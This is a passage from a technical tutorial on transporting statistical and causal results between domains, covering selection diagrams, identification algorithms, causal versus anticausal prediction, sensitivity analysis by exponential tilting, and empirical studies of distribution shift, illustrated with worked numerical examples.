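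P(w, x, y) = P(w) P(x given w) P(y given x, w).

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, add square nodes to a causal diagram to mark differences between domains and call the result a selection diagram. A square with an arrow into a variable means the variable's mechanism may differ between the source and the target. Together, the squares act as the domain indicator S.

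The analyst makes an assumption by leaving an arrow or square out of the diagram. If no square points to Y, the analyst is assuming that customers of the same age who see the same advertisement buy at the same rate in both countries. Adding an unnecessary square can't make a resulting formula wrong, but it may prevent the analyst from finding one.

To find out whether Y is independent of S given some covariates, the analyst checks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. A covariate blocks a path if it is the middle variable in a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). A collider, where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), blocks the path unless the covariates include B or one of its effects. For example, suppose age and wealth are unrelated, and the shop shows an advertisement only to customers who are old or rich. Among customers who saw it, anyone young must be rich, so age and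 wealth are related. If every path is blocked, Y is independent of S given the covariates.

### What the shop has to measure

| What differs | Square points to | What to measure in the new country |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' ages | W | The age distribution |
| The choice of advertisement | X | How often each age group sees it |
| Buying behaviour | Y | Purchases |

If only ages differ, the shop can take the new age distribution from a census and use its own records for everything else:

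Q(y given x) = Σ_w P(y given x, w) P(x given w) Q(w) / Σ_w P(x given w) Q(w).

Suppose 30 percent of customers at home are older, compared with 60 percent in the new country. The advertisement reaches 20 percent of younger customers and 80 percent of older ones. Among those who see it, 10 percent of the younger customers and 30 percent of the older ones buy.

| Share of all customers | Home | New country |
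|---|---|---|
| Younger, see the advertisement | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% |
| Older, see the advertisement | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |
| See it and buy | 1.4% + 7.2% = 8.6% | 0.8% + 14.4% = 15.2% |
| **Purchase rate among those who see it** | 8.6 / 38 = 22.6% | 15.2 / 56 = 27.1% |

The rate rises because older customers are 86 percent of the people who see the advertisement in the new country, compared with 63 percent at home. The weighting formula from the lung cancer example gives the same answer if the weights depend on age. A model that predicts 22.6 percent for everyone who sees the advertisement would have a Brier score of 0.175 at home and 0.200 in the new country.

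If only the choice of advertisement differs, the shop needs to know its new display policy, which it may have set itself. If it shows the advertisement to half of each age group, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 percent of those who see it will buy. If it instead reaches 80 percent of younger and 20 percent of older customers, 11.9 percent of those who see it will buy. Customers of a given age respond to the advertisement as they do at home, but different people see it.

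If buying behaviour differs in the new country, perhaps because people there have less money, the shop's records and a census are consistent with any purchase rate. Correa and Bareinboim conclude that the shop then has to learn the new country's rate from data collected there.

### S-admissible covariates

When ages differ, the square is connected to Y by the path S → W → Y. Conditioning on the advertisement X does not block this path, so Y depends on S given X alone. Conditioning on age W does block it, so Y is independent of S given X and W. Conditional independence can therefore fail when a covariate is left out.

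When the choice of advertisement differs between countries, X is a collider on the path S → X ← W → Y. Using X as the only covariate opens this path, because the age distribution of customers who see the advertisement depends on the display policy. Adding W as a covariate blocks the path again.

S-admissibility is the form of conditional independence that Pearl and Bareinboim use for treatment effects. They check it after deleting every arrow into the treatment X, as randomising X would do. When the countries differ only in how the advertisement is chosen, the square's only arrow points into X, so the deletion disconnects the square and no covariates are needed. If the shop showed the advertisement to everyone, 16 percent would buy in either country, even though the purchase rate among those who actually see it can change from 22.6 to 11.9 percent.

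Adding a covariate can also break conditional independence. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) discusses a trial that gave schools in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai, an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. Families in Mumbai had higher incomes, and income affects children's results. If income and results share no unrecorded cause, researchers can estimate the effect in Mumbai by reweighting the Vadodara data to match Mumbai's incomes.

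If income and results share an unrecorded cause, such as parents' schooling, families with the same income may differ in schooling between the two cities, because a given income is more unusual for poorly educated parents in one city than in the other. In the diagram, income is a collider between the square and the unrecorded cause. Including income opens the path through that cause to results, while excluding it leaves open the path from the square through income to results. Hünermund and Bareinboim point out that this one additional link makes the effect impossible to transport in general.

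### A classifier moved without new inputs or labels

The 2011 paper also defines a version of the problem for predictions. A statistical relation is *observationally transportable* over a set of variables V* if its value in the target is identified from P, from the target distribution of V*, and from the causal diagrams of both domains. For a model with unlabelled target data, V* is usually the full set of covariates. In the shop example, V* is only age, because the shop has not yet shown anyone the advertisement abroad.

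Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which V* contains neither the classifier's input nor its label. With X for the input, Y for the label and Z₁ and Z₂ for two other variables, the arrows are Z₂ → Z₁ → Y → X and Z₂ → X, and a square points to Z₁. Only one factor changes between domains:

Q(x, y, z₁, z₂) = P(x given y, z₂) P(y given z₁) P(z₂) Q(z₁ given z₂).

Suppose Z₂ is age, Z₁ is smoking, Y is a lung disease and X is a cough. Half the people in each country are older. At home, 20 percent of each age group smoke, while in the new country 60 percent of older people do. The disease affects 30 percent of smokers and 10 percent of others. Of people with the disease, 80 percent cough. Among those without it, 20 percent of older people and 10 percent of younger people cough.

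At home, 11.2 percent of people have the disease and cough, and another 12.9 percent cough without having it, so a person with a cough has a 46 percent chance of having the disease. In the new country those shares are 14.4 and 12.1 percent, and the chance is 54 percent. A survey of smoking by age in the new country is enough to update the classifier, without recording coughs or diagnoses there.

If smoking were hard to measure, the analyst could record age and the disease instead. Some quantities in this diagram can be known without new data. For example, 15 percent of people in either country would cough if nobody had the disease, because this share depends only on age.

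### An algorithm for any diagram

Larger diagrams are hard to work through by hand. Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm takes the two domains' diagrams, a list of the variables measured in the target, and a question of the form "what is Q(y given x)?". It works roughly as follows:

1. Keep only the variables in the question and their direct and indirect causes, and drop any factors that cancel.
2. Split the remaining variables into groups that the analyst has to treat together, for example because they share an unrecorded cause.
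3. For each group with no square pointing into it, try to calculate its factor from source data.
4. Calculate the other factors from target data. If the target data lack a variable that this requires, report failure.
5. Multiply the factors, sum over the variables that are not in the question, and divide by the total over all values of y.

When only ages differ, W, X and Y form separate groups. The algorithm takes the factor for W from the target and the other two from the source, which produces the formula used above.

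The algorithm is *complete*, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, two models fit the diagrams and the available distributions but give different answers, so no other method can succeed without further assumptions. A shop that knew buying behaviour differed could still calculate the purchase rate if it assumed that people of every age in the new country buy exactly half as often as people of the same age at home. The algorithm can't use that assumption because the diagram's squares and arrows can't express it. The formula may also be wrong if the diagram is wrong, even though the algorithm is complete.

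The algorithm can succeed even when conditional independence fails for every set of recorded covariates. Correa and Bareinboim work through a diagram in which an unrecorded cause links a covariate to Y in the source but not in the target. In a simpler version, salespeople in the home country give vouchers mainly to customers who seem keen, and nobody records keenness. In the new country, the shop will hand out vouchers at random. A voucher affects purchases only by getting people to read the catalogue.

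In the home country, half the customers receive a voucher. Sixty percent of them read the catalogue, compared with 20 percent of the others. The recorded purchase rates are as follows.

| | Voucher | No voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Read the catalogue | 42% | 18% |
| Did not read it | 26% | 14% |

The purchase rate among voucher holders at home is 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 26 = 35.6 percent, but much of this reflects their keenness. The formula for the new country averages each row over all home customers, which restores the usual mix of keen and other people. This gives 30 percent for readers and 20 percent for non-readers. The purchase rate among people given vouchers at random will therefore be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 percent.

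Among voucher holders who read the catalogue, the rate is 42 percent at home and 30 percent in the new country, so conditional independence fails given both covariates. It also fails given either one alone or neither. The rate is still identified because the diagram supplies other assumptions.

This literature assumes overlap. Correa and Bareinboim, for example, assume in a footnote that every combination of values has positive probability. If the shop never showed the advertisement to younger customers at home but plans to do so abroad, the algorithm would still return the formula, so the analyst has to check overlap separately.

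### Why data cannot supply the diagram

Pearl and Bareinboim show in their 2014 paper that two causal diagrams can fit the same data but require different formulas. In their example, residents of two cities differ in language skill, which may only be a stand-in for age. The shop has a similar problem if it hasn't recorded its customers' ages but knows who pays in cash. At home, half the customers pay in cash, and 26 percent of them buy the product, compared with 14 percent of those who pay by card. In the new country, 70 percent pay in cash.

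| Why more people there pay in cash | Purchase rate |
|---|---|
| Local banking habits, where paying in cash itself affects purchases | 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 14 = 22.4% |
| Local banking habits, where cash is only a sign of age and ages are the same | 20% |
| Customers are older, and cash is only a sign of age | Depends on unrecorded figures |

The rate in the last row would be 26.7 percent if half of the home customers are older and if, whatever the age mix, 80 percent of older people and 20 percent of younger people pay in cash. Other figures that fit the same records give different rates. As in the clinic example, more data of the same kind would not help to choose between the explanations.

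You can't tell where the squares belong by comparing P with Q either. A change in one mechanism alters the distribution of everything downstream of it. Pearl and Bareinboim note that two domains can even have identical distributions but different mechanisms.

Data can still show that a diagram is wrong. If the shop assumes that only ages differ, then each age group should see the advertisement as often abroad as at home. If only half of older customers abroad see it, compared with 80 percent at home, the shop has to add a square at X. The shop can check this from display records before any purchases come in.

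### Predicting from causes and from consequences

The direction of causation affects which distribution is likely to stay the same. Prediction is *causal* when the covariates cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung cancer, and *anticausal* when the outcome causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms. The table assumes that X and Y have no unrecorded common cause.

| Diagram | Y given X | X given Y |
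|---|---|---|
| S → X → Y | Stays the same | Can change |
| X → Y ← S | Can change | Can change |
| S → Y → X | Can change | Stays the same |
| Y → X ← S | Can change | Can change |

Covariate shift is therefore a natural assumption when the covariates cause the outcome and only the covariates' distribution changes. Label shift is natural when the outcome causes the covariates and only the outcome's frequency changes. The causal direction alone does not justify either assumption, because a square at the effect breaks both.

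How people enter the data also matters. In the rash example, infection always caused the rash, yet the infected share of patients with a rash stayed the same when doctors referred people because of their rashes. The clinics differed in which patients they saw, but the disease worked the same way in both. Hünermund and Bareinboim explain that arrows run into S in diagrams of this kind of selection, but out of the squares in a selection diagram.

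### Models of cognitive impairment

Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, compared the two kinds of predictor using data on 1,737 people from a North American study of Alzheimer's disease. They drew a causal diagram from the medical literature and added 13 arrows after testing it against the data. They fitted equations to the diagram and used them to simulate new populations. Two were younger, with mean ages of 35 and 65 instead of about 74. Another had far fewer carriers of the risk gene APOE ε4, and another had a different mechanism for tau, a protein linked to the disease.

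The causal models used eight predictors, including age, APOE ε4, education and tau. The anticausal models used brain measurements and the score on a short cognitive test. Fehr and colleagues measured calibration by the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. In the population with a mean age of 35, this gap grew by 0.009 for the causal logistic regression and by 0.300 for the anticausal one. When APOE ε4 became rarer, the two kinds of model differed by only 0.008.

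The frequency of impairment fell only from 70.0 to 68.3 percent, too little to explain the large error. Average scores on the cognitive test rose from 27.3 to 29.6 out of 30, so the anticausal model probably treated younger people's higher scores as a sign of good health. Age had directly changed the consequences of impairment, so the assumptions of label shift and covariate shift both failed.

The AUC, by contrast, barely changed for the causal logistic regression, and for the anticausal one it rose by 0.03 in two of the new populations. Models with all the predictors ranked people best in every population. A hospital that only wants to decide whom to examine first might therefore prefer them, but a hospital that tells patients their risk needs good calibration.

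The study illustrates the theory but doesn't test whether it holds in real populations. Fehr and colleagues simulated every new population from their own diagram and never changed the mechanism for impairment, so the outcome had to keep the same relation to its causes. They acknowledge that they had no real external data. One simulated population also had a mean age of 35, while the original participants were aged 55 to 90. Logistic regression could extrapolate to these ages because the simulated relations were linear. Random forests can't extrapolate in this way, and they became much less well calibrated even when the predictors were causes of impairment.

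### When unrecorded causes change

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* examines what happens when a marker is one cause of a disease and the other causes change too. In its model, a person develops the disease only if they have a required cause and either the marker or an alternative cause. For breast cancer, the marker could be a BRCA1 mutation. In the numerical example, all three causes are more common in the target population. The marker rises from 25 to 33 percent of people, and the disease rises from 47 to 62 percent.

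| | Disease rate with marker | Disease rate without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| Target, true rates | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Target, if Y given X is stable | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| Target, if X given Y is stable | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Target, if all causes rise equally | 82.9% | 51.1% |

The last two rows use the true disease rate in the target. An analyst without target outcomes would need to get that rate from another source, such as a disease registry. "Equally" means that the odds of each cause rise by the same factor. In simulations where all three causes varied, this third assumption tended to lose the least information when the causes rose and fell together, but no method was best in every scenario.

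If the only data from the target is the share of people who have the marker, assuming covariate shift gives a disease rate of 50 percent there, and assuming label shift gives 76 percent. The true rate is 62 percent. So the fact that a marker is a cause of the disease isn't enough to justify assuming covariate shift when unrecorded causes also change.

### When nobody knows the diagram

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Bareinboim. He wrote in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* that causal graphs focus on conditional independence, while the problems he works on have "little to no conditional independence". He added in the discussion that a guarantee has limited practical use if everyone knows its assumptions are false. Another participant, Matt, claimed that researchers can almost never defend a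 full diagram in a real problem.

Gelman prefers hierarchical models, which estimate how much a quantity varies between settings. Suppose the shop already sells in many countries, where purchase rates in the two age groups average 10 and 30 percent. A country's two rates tend to be above or below average together, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The shop's forecast for the new country would be 27.1 percent, give or take about 4 points. Because the rates vary between countries, a selection diagram would need a square at Y, and the algorithm would report that the new country's rate is not identified, whether the rates differ by 2 points or 20.

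Bareinboim replied that analysts don't need to know every relation. They draw an arrow when they suspect that one variable affects another, and only leaving an arrow out firmly claims that there is no direct effect. He considers a result a real guarantee if it holds under explicit assumptions, because other researchers can examine those assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim also argue that the analysis shows what knowledge a task requires, even when researchers have only some of it.

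This reply is convincing about the value of stating assumptions, but an analyst who adds a square wherever a mechanism might differ will often end up with one at Y. If every mechanism has a square, nothing carries over. Hierarchical models avoid this by assuming that the new country resembles the earlier ones. With a single source country, the analyst has to guess how much countries vary, as Gelman accepts. An analyst can also combine the approaches, using a diagram to choose the covariates and a hierarchical model for the differences that remain. A partly known diagram can still yield a range of possible answers.

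*Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2026) presents a method that tries to find suitable covariates without a causal diagram. It compares a randomised trial in the source with ordinary records from the target. For each set of covariates, it estimates the probability that, among people with the same covariate values, the treated have the same outcome distribution in both datasets, and so do the untreated. If they do, the set is probably S-admissible and also accounts for who receives treatment in the target. The method assumes that errors from failing one of these conditions don't happen to cancel errors from failing the other. If no set seems likely enough to meet both, it gives no estimate.

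They tested the method on data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, which they altered so that no set of covariates was suitable. When the change affected 29 percent of customers, the method rejected the full set of covariates in all 20 runs, even with only 50 experimental cases. When it affected 15 percent, the method rejected the set in only 10 of 20 runs with 1,000 cases, so it can miss different behaviour in a small group.

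The method also needs recorded outcomes from the target country, so the shop could not use it before sales began there. Fehr and colleagues describe earlier methods that instead look for predictors whose relation to the outcome is stable across several labelled source domains. A shop with sales records from several countries could do this before entering another, but it would still have to assume that the relation stays the same in the new country.

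## How far the answer moves when conditional independence fails

A shop entering a new country has to assume that people there buy as similar customers at home do, which will rarely be exactly true. Sensitivity analysis calculates how far an estimate would move if an assumption failed by a stated amount. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) applies it to target risk by adding a number, η, for how much the distribution of outcomes differs between the two domains among cases with the same covariates. The data cannot determine η, but they identify the target risk for each value of it. The analyst therefore calculates the risk for a range of η values and reports all the results. The method still requires overlap.

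### Multiplying the odds

The method is called exponential tilting. In its simplest form, it multiplies the source probability of each outcome y by e^(ηy), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 among source cases with covariates x. The tilt multiplies p by e^η and leaves 1 − p alone, so

Q(Y = 1 given x) = e^η p / (e^η p + 1 − p), and

Q(Y = 0 given x) = (1 − p) / (e^η p + 1 − p).

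Dividing the first line by the second gives the source odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by e^η. If η = 0, conditional independence holds.

For example, doubling the odds raises a risk of 2 percent (odds of 2 to 98) to 3.9 percent (odds of 4 to 98), and a risk of 50 percent to 67 percent, not 100. Steingrimsson and colleagues write that the target probability is proportional to e^η times the source probability. Their estimation formulas include the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so they agree with the odds form, although the proportional statement alone can look as if the tilt multiplies the probability itself.

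The model's average loss for target cases with covariates x is then

[e^η p L(1, g(x)) + (1 − p) L(0, g(x))] / (e^η p + 1 − p),

and averaging this over the target covariates gives the target risk. The table does this for the earlier model that predicts a 4 percent chance of lung cancer for everyone, in a target population with equal numbers of light and heavy smokers.

| Odds multiplied by | η | Light smokers' risk | Heavy smokers' risk | Overall disease rate | Brier score |
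|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.060 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 3.0% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.9% | 19.3% | 11.6% | 0.109 |

If the odds could be anywhere from half to double those in the source, the Brier score could be anywhere from 0.032 to 0.109.

Label shift is a special case of this tilt. In the rash example, the outbreak multiplies the odds of infection by four, with or without a rash, so the two accuracies are the estimates for η = 0 (77.75 percent) and η = 1.39 (86 percent). Unlabelled data can determine the multiplier under label shift and in the tilting model of Cheng and colleagues, but they do not determine η here.

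The simplest tilt is more limited for continuous outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, setting η to 0.2 raises the average by 5 and leaves the spread unchanged. This tilt therefore cannot represent the earlier example in which patients' outcomes had the same average in both domains but varied more in the target.

*Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) offers an alternative for treatment effects, in which the analyst specifies a difference in average outcomes instead of a tilt. A difference in percentage points is easier to explain to a doctor than an odds multiplier. But subtracting 3 points from a light smoker's 2 percent risk would give a negative number, whereas multiplying the odds always gives a risk between 0 and 100 percent.

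### Ten-year deaths after heart surgery

Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the method with the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which began in 1975. Of 2,099 eligible patients with stable heart disease, 780 joined a randomised trial and 1,319 declined but agreed to follow-up. The source data came from 430 patients who declined randomisation and had surgery. The target was the 337 trial participants who had surgery, and the analysis used only their covariates. The outcome was death within ten years.

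Both groups had an average age of 51, but about 74 percent of the source patients had disease in the vessels nearest the heart, compared with 61 percent of the target patients. The covariates included this disease, but conditional independence would fail if the patients who declined randomisation also differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how ill they felt.

The researchers chose the range for η by asking what share of the target patients might have died. For each assumed share μ, they found the η at which the target patients' tilted risks average μ. In the source, 18.6 percent of patients died within ten years. The researchers used half and double that figure, 9.3 and 37.2 percent, as the limits for μ. This gave a range for η of −0.95 to 1.25, which multiplies the odds of death by between 0.39 and 3.5. Across this range, the estimated Brier score of their risk model ran from 0.11 to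 0.27.

Most of that width comes from the assumed death rate. A rule that predicts 18.6 percent for everyone would score 0.093 if 9.3 percent of the target patients died and 0.268 if 37.2 percent did, which is nearly the same range. The fitted model probably adds little to this rule because it uses 20 covariates and was fitted to only about 215 patients, about 40 of whom died.

Half and double are conventional limits, and outside information can often justify a narrower range. If national records showed that 15 to 22 percent of such patients die within ten years, the constant rule's score would lie between 0.13 and 0.17. The records would have to cover the same kind of patient and count deaths over the same period. An analyst with several labelled source domains can also see how much outcomes vary between them. If patients with the same covariates have a risk of 10 percent in one hospital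 and 18 percent in another, the odds differ by a factor of about two, so a range that allowed a smaller difference for a third hospital would be hard to defend.

Estimation also becomes more sensitive to errors in the outcome model. When η = 0, the researchers' main estimator is the doubly robust one from the lung cancer example. For a yes-or-no outcome and any other η, a good model of who belongs to which domain can no longer make up for a bad model of the outcome, because the analyst needs the outcome model to calculate the tilted risks. A second version restores double robustness, but analysts can't use flexible machine learning methods with it. In the heart study, a more flexible pair of models gave similar results to the logistic regressions. In the journal version, Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues apply the method to lung cancer screening instead.

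### Limiting the change without modelling it

A single multiplier moves everyone's risk in the same direction, but some kinds of patients may be at higher risk in the target domain and others at lower risk. An analyst can allow for this by setting a limit on how much risk can change and finding the least and most favourable outcomes within that limit for each kind of patient separately.

If the probability of the outcome changes by at most δ for every x, a classifier's accuracy changes by at most δ, and the Brier score by at most δ times the average of |1 − 2g(X)| in the target. The table shows the results of different values of δ for the rash model at the target clinic, where the estimate under conditional independence is 77.75 percent.

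| Assumption about the target clinic | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier for all patients, from 0.5 to 2 | 67.3% | 84.0% |
| Separate multipliers for patients with and without a rash, each from 0.5 to 2 | 63.9% | 87.4% |
| Infection probability changes by at most 10 points in each group | 67.75% | 87.75% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

The second range is wider than the first because the errors no longer offset each other. When every patient's odds of infection fall, the model is wrong more often about patients with a rash but less often about the rest. In the second row's worst case, infection becomes rarer among patients with a rash and more common among those without, so the model is wrong more often about both groups.

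For the constant 4 percent model, separate multipliers would make no difference, because every extra case of lung cancer raises its Brier score. The simple tilt is therefore a reasonable summary for a model that always predicts below 50 percent, but it can overstate a classifier's accuracy. All of these ranges depend on the limit. The outbreak quadrupled the odds, and the true accuracy of 86 percent lies outside the first range.

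### Bounds from several sources and a diagram

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use knowledge about mechanisms instead of a numerical limit. The analyst supplies labelled data from one or more source domains and a selection diagram that marks, for each source, which mechanisms may differ from those in the target. If the data and diagram do not identify the target risk, the method looks for the highest risk in any target consistent with both. The analyst need not know the form of any mechanism or how much it might change.

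In one of their examples, Y depends on whether the number of causes present, out of ten, is odd or even, and an unrecorded factor flips the result 20 percent of the time. A variable W indicates that factor almost perfectly in both source domains, but the mechanism that generates W may differ in the target domain. In every domain, another variable, Z, takes the value of Y 90 percent of the time and the value of W otherwise. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers, and its last column follows directly from this description.

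| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | One possible target | Worst case, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | 100% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

The first classifier is the best in source 1 but the worst in the target, because W could always be misleading there. The classifier that uses Z does well even though Y causes Z, because the mechanism that produces Z is the same everywhere. It can be wrong only in the 10 percent of cases where Z copies W.

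For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues train neural networks to search for the worst target. The search can stop before reaching it. In this example, the search found worst cases of 90 percent for the first classifier and 5 percent for the third, but the true values are 100 and 10 percent.

A second example has a much larger gap. X and Y are yes-or-no variables with an unrecorded common cause, and the classifier predicts that Y is the opposite of X. The target shares its mechanism for Y with source 1 and its mechanism for X with source 2. The classifier is wrong for about 10 percent of cases in source 1 and 5 percent in source 2. The reported worst-case error in the target is 18 percent, but the stated constraints allow an error of about 96 percent. Dividing the cases into three groups by how Y responds to X shows why.

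| Group | Share of cases | X in source 1 | X in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is always 0 | 72.25% | 1 | 0 |
| Y is always 1 | 18.25% | 0 | 1 for 14% of all cases, 0 for the rest |
| Y equals X | 9.5% | 1 for half of them | 0 |

These groups reproduce the data from source 1, and X equals 1 in 14 percent of target cases, as in source 2. The classifier is right only about cases in the second group with X = 0, which make up 4.25 percent of target cases. With so few variables, standard linear programming software can find the exact worst case. For larger problems, a search can show that a target this bad could exist, but it doesn't prove that no target is worse.

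Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested image classifiers that decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more. The digit's colour matched the label in 90 percent of images in one source and 80 percent in the other, and colour and label could be related in any way in the target. The search found worst-case errors of 95 percent for ordinary training and 65 percent for invariant risk minimisation, compared with 25 percent for a classifier trained on grey images. By repeatedly finding a bad target and retraining on it, the researchers produced a classifier for coloured images with a worst-case error of about 25 percent. They note that the comparison favours their method because only it had access to the diagram.

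| Method | Data needed | What the analyst must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | Labelled source data and target covariates | A range for the odds multiplier | The target risk for each value |
| Limits on the change | Labelled source data and target covariates | The largest change for any kind of case | Lowest and highest target risk |
| Partial transportability | Labelled data from one or more sources | A diagram showing which mechanisms may differ | Highest target risk |

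### How often the relation changes

A limit on the change is easier to defend with evidence of how much outcomes have changed elsewhere. When target outcomes are available, researchers can split a model's change in performance into a covariate part and an outcome part, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) does before looking for the subgroups with the largest losses. The covariate part is the change that would have occurred if outcomes had kept the same relation to the covariates, and the outcome part is the rest. In the rash example, accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent during the outbreak, with a covariate part of −2.25 points and an outcome part of +8.25 points.

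Liu, Wang and colleagues made a similar split in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), for models that use tables of data about people, taxi rides and traffic accidents. They trained 22 kinds of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, and moved them between US states, between cities or between years. For the split, they used the best configuration of XGBoost, a popular method, and compared outcomes only among the kinds of case that occur in both domains. They chose seven moves to illustrate the results.

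| Prediction | Move | Fall in accuracy, in points | Share due to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
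| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last move by changing the mix of ages. They report that outcomes accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2 percent of the domain pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, although their introduction says 80 percent. The number of pairs this covers is also unclear, because they give 169 both as the number with large falls and as the total across the seven settings. The figure covers only moves on which models did badly, so it does not mean that outcomes change in 87 percent of all moves. The pairs also reuse a few datasets.

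These results can help set δ. Outcomes account for about 9 points of the fall in Puerto Rico, so the probability of a high income given the covariates must have changed by at least about 9 points on average. A limit of 5 points would have been too low.

The differences were largest among college-educated people in occupations such as management, law and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was involved, and adding each person's English proficiency to the covariates reduced the fall in accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same covariate made no significant difference when they moved the model to South Dakota. An extra covariate can largely restore conditional independence for one target without helping for another, and the researchers needed outcomes from Puerto Rico to work out which covariate to try.

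Later studies of tabular data agree. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of domains and again finds that changes in outcomes are the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests 7,650 moves between places, attributes these changes to missing variables and hidden confounders. It contrasts tables with images, which people tend to label the same way wherever they come from.

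*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes combined shifts in healthcare, such as a change in both the covariates and their relation to the outcome, as "more common than not". *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) presents another method, which can measure both kinds of change even where the domains do not overlap. Like the other methods for splitting a change in performance into parts, it needs labelled data from the target domain.

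Analysts seem to vary the assumption less often than this evidence justifies. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review, found that 12 of 20 studies that applied treatment effects to a new population reported a sensitivity analysis. Most of these changed the covariates, the target population, the estimator or the handling of missing data. Such changes can show that a result depends on the analyst's choices, but an unrecorded cause can bias every result even when the results are stable. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* recommends assessing whether the conditions are plausible before making any estimate.

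### Checks that can refute conditional independence

An analyst with several labelled source domains can compare outcomes across them among cases with the same covariates. If 60-year-old smokers have a 10 percent risk of heart disease in one hospital and 18 percent in another, and chance cannot explain the gap, the covariates do not account for the differences between hospitals. The target domain could still match one of the two, but the analyst would need a reason to say which.

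A related outcome recorded in both domains can also help test conditional independence. Suppose the family doctors in Manchester have no records of later heart disease but do record chronic lung disease. If 12 percent of the hospital's 60-year-old smokers have lung disease and 5 percent of the family doctors' do, the two groups differ in something the covariates miss. This refutes conditional independence only for lung disease, but it counts against the assumption for heart disease to the extent that the same missing causes, such as how heavily people smoke, affect both.

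*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a machine learning model reveals about the examples used to train it. This requires knowing how the model would score similar examples it was not trained on, but the available ones come from a different distribution. The researchers fit a formula for the scores on the examples least like the training data, then test it on held-back examples that are more like the training data. They repeat this over different distances to see how fast the error grows, and use the expected error at the full distance to correct their estimate. The test can reveal an unreliable formula or a poor choice of covariates, but it cannot detect a change that occurs only in the target, because all the held-back examples come from the source.

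No check without target outcomes can confirm conditional independence. If the odds of the outcome doubled at every x in the target alone, the source data and the target covariates would stay the same, and so would the result of every test based on them. A test that wrongly rejects the assumption 5 percent of the time would therefore detect the change only 5 percent of the time. Adding more source domains does not help, because their outcomes would also stay the same. Measuring a related outcome does not help either, because lung disease can be equally common in the source and the target even when the odds of heart disease have doubled among people with and without it.

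### What a few hundred labels buy

A random sample of labelled target cases measures accuracy directly. With n labels and an accuracy of a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 400 labels and an accuracy near 80 percent, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 100 labels the margin is about 8 points, and with 1,600 it is about 2.

The 4-point margin is about half as wide as the range for the rash model under multipliers from 0.5 to 2, and it remains valid even if the true multiplier is 4. But the sample has to be random. If a clinic labels only the patients whom doctors chose to test, it has the same selection problem as in the intensive care example.

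The same labels can narrow the range for η. Suppose 36 of 400 people in the half-and-half smoking population develop lung cancer. The disease rate is then 9 percent, give or take about 2.8 points, and the odds multiplier lies between roughly 1 and 2. The estimate of sensitivity is much less precise, because it uses only the 36 people with cancer. If the model flags about 80 percent of them, the margin of error is about 13 points. Guarantees for each class separately require many more labels.

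If the target has recorded outcomes, the analyst can also estimate the target risk both directly from those outcomes and from the source data under conditional independence. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* derives formulas for both estimates for predictions under a chosen treatment. As with the intensive care check, if the two estimates differ by more than chance can explain, at least one assumption is false, but agreement does not confirm that all of them hold.

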